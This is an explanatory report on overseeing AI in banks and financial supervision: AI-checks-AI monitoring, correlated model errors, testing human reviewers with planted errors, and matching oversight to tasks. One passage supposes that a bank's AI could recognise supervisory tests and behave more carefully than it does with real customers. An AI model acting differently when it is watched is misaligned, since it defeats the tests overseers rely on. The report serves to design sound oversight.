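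The reply is convincing for one bank, if it is willing to pay for staff and spare systems that do nothing on most days. It is weaker for the financial system as a whole. If forty banks switched off the same vendor's AI on the same afternoon, their fallbacks would start at once and might all try to sell the same bonds. No bank can test for that alone, and consortium members said in June that effective tests of contagion might require firms to take part together.

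### AI that checks AI

A bank that replaces reviewers with logs and alerts still needs somebody to read them. The FSB's June draft accepts that monitoring may need to be continuous or performed by AI, although firms and individuals remain accountable. In May 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervisors. It describes authorities that are themselves experimenting with "AI as a judge", in which one AI assesses another's performance, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

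An AI checker's main advantage is that it can read every file. In the earlier example, the bank's AI makes 50,000 decisions a day, 500 of them wrong, and its fifty reviewers have time for 3,500 files. If they choose files at random, they catch about 21 errors.

Now suppose a second AI reads all 50,000 files first. It misses 200 of the errors because of a weakness it shares with the first AI, spots 90% of the other 300, and wrongly flags 1% of the correct decisions. It therefore flags 270 errors and 495 correct decisions, a total of 765 files, which the reviewers can easily read. If they recognise 60% of the flagged errors, they catch 162, nearly eight times as many as before.

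The reviewers have time for another 2,735 files. If they pick these at random from the ones the checker passed, they will come across about 13 of the 230 errors it missed, and recognise about eight. That is few for 2,735 reviews, but these reviews are how the bank finds out about the weakness its two AIs share. A bank that had people read only the flagged files would catch almost as many errors, but might never learn of the ones the checker missed.

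AI models seem to share many weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies built them. Buying the checking model from a second vendor may therefore help less than a bank expects.

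A crude checker can be more useful because it works differently from a language model. A short program that flags any large cost appearing only once in three years of accounts would catch the bakery's repair bill. It would miss many other problems, but not the same ones a language model would miss.

A mistake is more dangerous when many banks share it. The consortium's members noted that firms have limited control over updates from AI vendors, which often arrive at short notice. Suppose forty banks use the same model, and each receives 2,000 small-business applications a month and normally refuses 30% of them. An update makes the model slightly harsher on firms with irregular costs, and refusals rise to 31%. At a single bank, chance alone typically moves the monthly rate by about one percentage point, so nobody would notice the rise. In the forty banks' combined figures, chance moves the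 rate by only about 0.16 points, so the rise would be unmistakable. This mistake hurts the bakery more than one bank's error would, because the other thirty-nine banks are likely to refuse it for the same reason.

Using different models reduces the risk of correlated failures but doesn't remove it. Consortium members warned that firms' systems could still fail together because they act fast, with little supervision, and depend on the same infrastructure.

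### Connecting the supervisor to the banks

Someone who sees all forty banks has to make that comparison, which is a good argument for linking supervisors' systems directly to the firms' systems. Danielsson and Uthemann have proposed such links between AI systems, and the Mills Review envisages an AI-enabled "agentic supervisory model" for the FCA. The supervisor could send the same invented loan applications, or the same hypothetical market crash, to every bank's system overnight and compare the answers, which would reveal much more than an inspector's questionnaire.

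A bank's AI might recognise these tests and answer more carefully than it does with real customers, so the supervisor would also have to compare the test answers with the bank's actual decisions. The supervisor's own AI may miss the same problems as the banks' AIs if it runs on a similar model. A permanent connection to forty banks would be an attractive target for hackers.

The greatest danger would come from letting the supervisor's system issue instructions. One bank's mistake affects mainly its own customers and trading partners, but a mistaken instruction would reach every bank at once. Supervisors could more safely start with links that only collect information, leaving officials to decide how to act on it. Many supervisors would first need more staff who can interpret it.

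### Where process control is stronger, and where it is a retreat

Process control works best when a fixed rule can detect a serious error, the error shows quickly, and the firm can stop without causing more damage. The tasks in this table meet those conditions to very different degrees.

| Task | Can a fixed rule recognise a serious error? | When does the error show? | Better form of control |
|---|---|---|---|
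| Executing trades | Usually, from price, size or position | Seconds to minutes | Process control |
| Small credit limits | Only in total | Months | Process control, with sampling and appeals |
| A £40,000 business loan | Rarely | Years, or never if the bank refuses | Process control, plus review of doubtful files |
| Selling £2 billion of bonds in a crisis | The size, but not whether the sale is wise | Minutes to days, often too late | Limits set in advance, plus a person when there is time |
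| Ordering a bank to take less risk | No | Years | Case review |

In trading, process control would be stronger than case review even if case review were free. Someone approving Knight Capital's orders one at a time would probably have passed most of them, because the fault was in the total and individual orders were not obviously wrong.

For small credit limits, the main argument for controlling the whole process instead of reviewing each decision is cost. If a team that sets the AI's limits, tests it and samples its decisions costs £1 million a year, and the AI makes 12.5 million decisions in that time, the team costs 8 pence per decision, compared with £4 for a review. Some customers will get a wrong answer that an officer would have corrected, so the bank also needs to offer them an appeal heard by a person.

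Relying on process control alone would be a step backward in the bakery's case. Through monitoring, the bank might eventually learn that it refuses too many bakeries, and the next version of the software might be better, but neither would get this baker an oven. Correcting the decision depends on a fact about one business, and somebody has to be able to call and ask for it.

Liquidity management is the hardest task to assign to either process control or review of each decision. Limits on how much the AI may sell in an hour protect the bank when prices fall too fast for a treasurer to approve each sale. But the bank sets those limits in calm times, when it knows little about the crisis they are meant for. The treasurer therefore needs the power to change them during the day, and a forecast from a source other than the AI to guide those changes.

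Human officials should decide whether to order a bank to take less risk. A supervisor makes few such decisions, each can affect thousands of people, and a court may ask for the reasons. The officials' time is a small expense by comparison, and no statistic about past rulings could show that a particular ruling is right.

If a bank replaces its reviewers with limits, the limits will cost it money too, whenever they stop a profitable trade or a loan that a rival then makes. Managers will want to raise them. However, somebody has to decide to raise a limit, and the bank can record who did it and when, whereas human review can gradually disappear without anyone deciding to end it.

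## What makes oversight substantive, and how can it be tested?

A bank that keeps its human reviewers still has to find out whether their reviews change anything. To do that, it has to know what reviewers need to do the job, and then test whether they catch wrong decisions.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to propose four conditions. In their view, a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if that person has all four:

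- *Causal power*: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: the person can choose a course of action and follow it through, which someone who is exhausted may be unable to do.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

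The loan officer who overturned the refusal of the bakery's application had the authority to approve it, had access to the repair bill, was alert enough to notice it, and wanted to get the decision right. If any one of these had been missing, the refusal would have stood.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result. By that standard, an officer who gets two minutes per file is not fully responsible for a bad loan, which supports Elish's complaint about moral crumple zones.

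The conditions are vague about how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and colleagues left them vague on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. But this vagueness also lets almost any bank claim to meet the conditions.

Gaube and colleagues offer a more detailed framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* and judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They divide epistemic access into whether the right information is available, whether overseers notice it, and whether they interpret it correctly. They also separate an overseer's ability to intervene from whether the intervention is feasible, given its cost and the time available. That distinction is useful in finance, where a treasurer may have full authority to stop a £2 billion bond sale but no feasible way to manage the bank's cash without it.

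Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on finance. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave the checking to the other. A bank that requires two signatures on a large loan could have the same problem. Neither group has measured whether reviewers who meet its conditions catch more errors.

### How cost pressure weakens each condition

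A bank can take away a reviewer's causal power by removing the alternative to the AI, even if it keeps the override button. Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", which make no difference, from real options that are merely unattractive. Budget cuts can make a real option so unattractive that nobody takes it.

The remedy is to pay for a workable alternative to the AI. *Human review*, part of the AI guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests a fallback that can stand in for an agreed time while developers repair the AI. On the earlier figures, a loan application costs £60 to handle by hand and £5 with AI and a reviewer. A bank with 100,000 applications a year could handle 2,000 of them by hand for an extra £110,000, or £1.10 per application. This would keep a small team in practice, but the expense would look wasteful in any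 year when the AI worked.

People may also feel less involved when they have no alternative. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment with a simulated drone crash in which overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. The experiment measured how they felt, so it doesn't show that they would have missed more errors.

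Reviewers need time to check the facts, and a manager can cut that time without changing any policy. An officer who has to finish 200 files a day can't phone a business to check its details. The ICO tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload. A fixed limit on files per reviewer would protect their time better than a general promise, because if the volume of files doubled, the bank would have to hire more reviewers or openly send them a smaller share. When a decision is needed sooner than even a competent reviewer could make it, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends limits set in advance instead of a queue for human approval.

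Officers' self-control suffers when a bank fills their day with similar files. Sterz and colleagues point out that oversight fails when the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, however conscientious that person is. Breaks, rotation and letting officers make some decisions themselves all help, but they reduce the number of files officers clear. Participants in small workshops run by Faas and colleagues also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI worked, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers, all of which are cheap enough for a bank to try.

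Pay affects people's intentions, and Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting the AI's output quickly. Paperwork can also encourage acceptance. Suppose an officer reads 40 files in a seven-hour day, or about one every ten minutes. If accepting the AI's decision takes one click and overriding it requires a ten-minute report, each override takes up the time for another file. Sterz and colleagues worry that people may not override when they should if they have to file such a report. But the ICO wants a log of overrides with reasons, and a bank does need those reasons to learn from the overrides. A bank could reduce the conflict by asking for one line of explanation on each override and on a random sample of acceptances.

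The ICO also says that staff need "the appropriate authority, incentives and support" to override an AI. For a bank, that means judging officers on the quality of all their decisions, including those where they agreed with the AI. An officer who makes a reasonable objection that turns out to be wrong shouldn't lose a bonus or a promotion over it. But Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs may override an AI just to feel needed.

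Good incentives are hard to maintain if the head of lending controls the reviewers' pay. A lending team losing customers to a faster rival will want quicker approvals, and its reviewers will know it. The ICO wants reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, with reporting lines that reflect this. A bank could let the second line set caseloads and approve any cut in the number of reviewers. Reviewers who sit far from the business may know less about its customers, so a bank could keep them close to borrowers while someone outside the lending team decides their pay and workload.

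### Five measurements and how to game them

An inspector could turn these conditions into a checklist, but Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that a firm can pass a checklist without having effective oversight. The inspector could instead watch overseers at work and record whether they detect and correct bad outputs. This is expensive and requires people who know how to run experiments. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, since a new version of the AI or a change of staff could make the old result useless.

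A bank could use five measurements, and a manager under pressure could game all of them.

| Measurement | What it can show | How to game it | How to make gaming harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Plant easy errors, or warn the reviewers | Let the second line choose the errors and keep the dates secret |
| Overrides and their later outcomes | Whether overrides improve decisions | Override trivial cases, or report only the successes | Decide in advance which outcomes count and when |
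| Time per case | Whether a proper review was possible | Leave files open while doing other work | Compare the time with documents opened and calls made |
| Blind second decisions | Whether the AI's answer sways reviewers | Pick easy files, or let the second reviewer see the answer | Choose files at random and hide all earlier decisions |
| Drills with the AI switched off | Whether staff can do the work themselves | Pick a quiet day and bring in extra staff | Give no warning and keep normal staffing |

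The override rate is the easiest of these measures to collect, but it is easy to misread because it doesn't show how many errors the AI made or whether the overrides were correct. Suppose reviewers override 50 of an AI's 10,000 decisions, a rate of 0.5%. If the AI made 60 errors and the reviewers corrected 50 of them, they caught 83% of the errors. If it made 1,000 errors and they corrected 50, they caught only 5%. They may also have overturned 50 correct decisions and caught no errors at all.

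An override rate of zero is informative only after a reviewer has checked enough files. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing". But if the AI is wrong 1% of the time and a good reviewer catches 60% of its errors, that reviewer has about a 55% chance of finding nothing to override in 100 files. In 500 files, the chance falls to about 5%. An officer who reads 40 files a day takes two and a half working weeks to read 500.

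Later outcomes show whether the overrides were right, except where an officer refused a loan that the AI had approved. The bank could check those refusals by making a small random share of the loans anyway, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

Chan and colleagues propose a related measure for AI research, which compares how many defects turn up later in work that received different levels of review. A bank using this measure would have to assign review levels at random. Otherwise its most carefully reviewed files would probably show the most defects, because it sends the hardest files for careful review.

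In a blind second decision, another officer judges the same file without seeing what the AI or the first officer decided. Suppose officers who can't see the AI's answer agree with it on 85% of files, and officers who can see it agree on 99%. Seeing the AI's answer therefore changes about 14 decisions in every 100. Some of those changes may be improvements, so the bank still needs data on outcomes to judge them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends a cheaper version, in which reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

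A drill tests whether staff can take over from the AI. They work without it for a morning while the bank records the backlog, the errors and how long it takes to return to normal. A team that copes on a quiet day may still fail at a busy time, such as the last day of the tax year.

### What 40 out of 50 tells a board

Suppose a bank's second line plants 50 errors among the files that its loan officers review, and the officers catch 40. The detection rate is 80%, but because the sample is small, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 67% to 89%.

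The board could reasonably conclude that its officers aren't just clicking "accept", and that they probably catch at least two-thirds of errors like the planted ones. It couldn't conclude that they meet a target of 75%, because the interval extends well below that. If the officers caught 36 out of 50 the following year, the board couldn't tell whether they had got worse, since chance can easily move the result by that much. The bank would need around 250 planted errors to narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side.

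The average may also hide officers who catch almost nothing. Suppose ten officers each received five of the errors. Eight officers caught all five and two caught none, which also makes 40 out of 50. An officer who normally catches 80% of errors would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 tests, so this is very unlikely to be bad luck. Every file those two officers receive goes out effectively unchecked. The interval above is also too narrow in this case, because it assumes that each error has the same chance of being caught.

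The result also depends heavily on which errors the bank plants. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers, and most caught more of the blatant planted errors than the subtle ones. Suppose a bank's officers caught 29 of 30 blatant planted errors and 11 of 20 subtle ones, or 80% overall. At those rates, they would catch only about 65% of the AI's real errors if three-quarters of those were subtle.

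Some errors are hard to notice because they consist of missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, but a bank should test whether they do by planting omissions as well as wrong numbers, such as a credit memo that leaves out a lawsuit. Even then, the test can only include kinds of error that someone has thought of.

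The board also needs to know how often officers overturn correct decisions, because an officer who overturned every decision would catch all 50 errors. By the earlier break-even rule, officers who catch 80% of errors when the AI is wrong 1% of the time break even only if they overturn no more than about 0.8% of its correct decisions. To be fairly confident that they stay below that rate, the bank would have to see them review about 370 correct decisions without overturning any.

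The test should also resemble ordinary work, in which one file in a hundred is wrong. If the bank hides 50 errors among 250 files, one in five is wrong, and officers will soon become suspicious. The bank could instead plant one error per hundred real files. That would take 5,000 files, which ten officers each reading 40 a day would finish in less than three weeks. The planted files should belong to invented applicants, so that no real bakery loses its loan because of a test, and the bank has to stop any payment before it goes out. It also needs somebody to answer the phone as the invented baker, because otherwise the test would penalise the officers who check most carefully.

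Workload also affects how many errors a reviewer catches. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer looked for one planted error in each draft. It caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Human detection rates may not rise in the same way, but a rate measured in a quiet week, with half an hour per file, does little to predict the rate in a normal week with two minutes per file.

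Finally, officers can catch errors only in the files that reach them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at the AI company Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. In the earlier example, where reviewers have time for only a random 7% of files, they would catch less than 6% of all errors even if they detected 80% of the errors in the files they read. The second line should therefore plant errors before files are selected for review, so that the test covers selection as well as review.

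### Who has run such a test?

No bank, insurer or financial supervisor appears to have published data on how often the people who oversee its AI catch its errors, though some may have tested this privately.

The closest official evidence on human review comes from recruitment. The ICO found that employers using automated hiring tools involved humans inconsistently. Managers considered the scores and answers of successful candidates, but might reject others with a click because the software had scored them low. A bank has the same reason to examine the loans it makes more closely than the ones it refuses. The ICO's guidance also suggests "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers contribute meaningfully, but gives no results.

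Financial supervisors and banks have already used covert tests for other purposes. In 2012 Britain's Financial Services Authority, the predecessor of the FCA, sent mystery shoppers to six large banks and building societies to ask for investment advice. It made 231 visits and had concerns about the advice in roughly a quarter of them. Many banks also send their own staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks.

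Banks might avoid testing their reviewers because of the cost and because a court or supervisor may later read the results. A bank whose test shows that its officers catch only 20% of errors has that failure on record, while a bank that never ran the test can still say that a trained person reviews every file. Supervisors could change this incentive by requiring the test and by treating a bank that hides or avoids a poor result more harshly than one that reports it and fixes the problem. They would have to compare the difficulty of the tests as well as the scores, because banks would otherwise plant easy errors to score better than their competitors.

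*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests that organisations should also collect reports of near misses and check afterwards whether reviewers could have changed the outcome. This costs less than planting errors and would help with rare decisions, where a bank could never collect 50 cases.

### Matching oversight to the task

Tests like these suit some tasks much better than others. Danielsson and Uthemann compare tasks using six criteria, four of which appeared in an earlier table. All six help to show what kind of human oversight is feasible. Their ratings cover fraud checks and the failure of a large bank but not small-business credit, so the middle column below extends the criteria to it.

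| Criterion | Fraud checks | Small-business credit | Rescue of a large bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: is there enough to learn from? | Ample | Ample for loans made, missing for loans refused | Rare |
| Mutability: do the rules change in response to events? | Very little | Little in normal times, more in a recession | Fully |
| Objectives: can people state them clearly? | Clear | Mostly clear, though profit and fair treatment can conflict | Complex |
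| Authority: who can decide? | One person | One officer, or a committee for large loans | Several bodies |
| Responsibility: can people assign blame for misconduct or damage? | Mostly clear | Mostly clear if the bank keeps good records | Often unclear |
| Consequences: how bad is a mistake? | Small | Moderate for the bank, possibly severe for the borrower | Severe |

For fraud checks, a human on the loop is usually enough. The AI can block a suspicious payment in a fraction of a second, while analysts approve its rules, sample its decisions and quickly hear appeals from customers whose payments it blocked. Planted errors work well here because the bank can invent hundreds of fraudulent payments and learn the result the same day. The favourable ratings in the table apply to routine checks under stable rules. Danielsson and Uthemann rate organised crime and terrorism, where data are limited,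 separately. Because criminals change their methods, the bank should plant new kinds of fraud as well as familiar ones.

Small-business credit calls for a mix of AI decisions and human review. Danielsson and Uthemann count credit allocation among the tasks where AI has already proved useful, so it would be hard to justify having an officer read every file. The AI could decide the clear cases, while officers handle the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest, including refusals. Officers need time to call the applicant. The bank can measure their detection rate within weeks, but may wait years to learn whether their overrides were right. In a recession, past data become less reliable and more files should go to people, so the bank needs spare reviewers before the recession starts, though cost pressure will make them hard to keep.

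Rescuing a large bank requires more than one human in the loop. Danielsson and Uthemann explain that in the worst crises political leaders take charge, because only they have the legitimacy to change the law or move large amounts of public money. Central bankers, supervisors, judges and private firms contribute what they know, some of it confidential until then. The solution may also be one that no earlier data would have suggested. Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of Sweden's central bank, which dealt with a banking crisis in 1992 by separating good assets from bad ones. AI can still help by comparing the cost of different options, preferably alongside a second analysis that doesn't depend on the same system.

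Nobody can measure a detection rate for such rescues, because they are too rare and experts may disagree for years about whether a decision was right. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest testing the authorities' AI in tabletop exercises, where it responds to an invented crisis. The same exercises could test the officials. The organisers could give them an AI-written rescue plan that relies on a foreign subsidiary's cash, which the foreign regulator would refuse to release, and see whether anyone objects before the markets open on Monday. If an authority ran two exercises a year for five years and officials caught the flaw in eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 49% to 94%. With so wide a range, the authority would learn more from studying the two failures than from the score.
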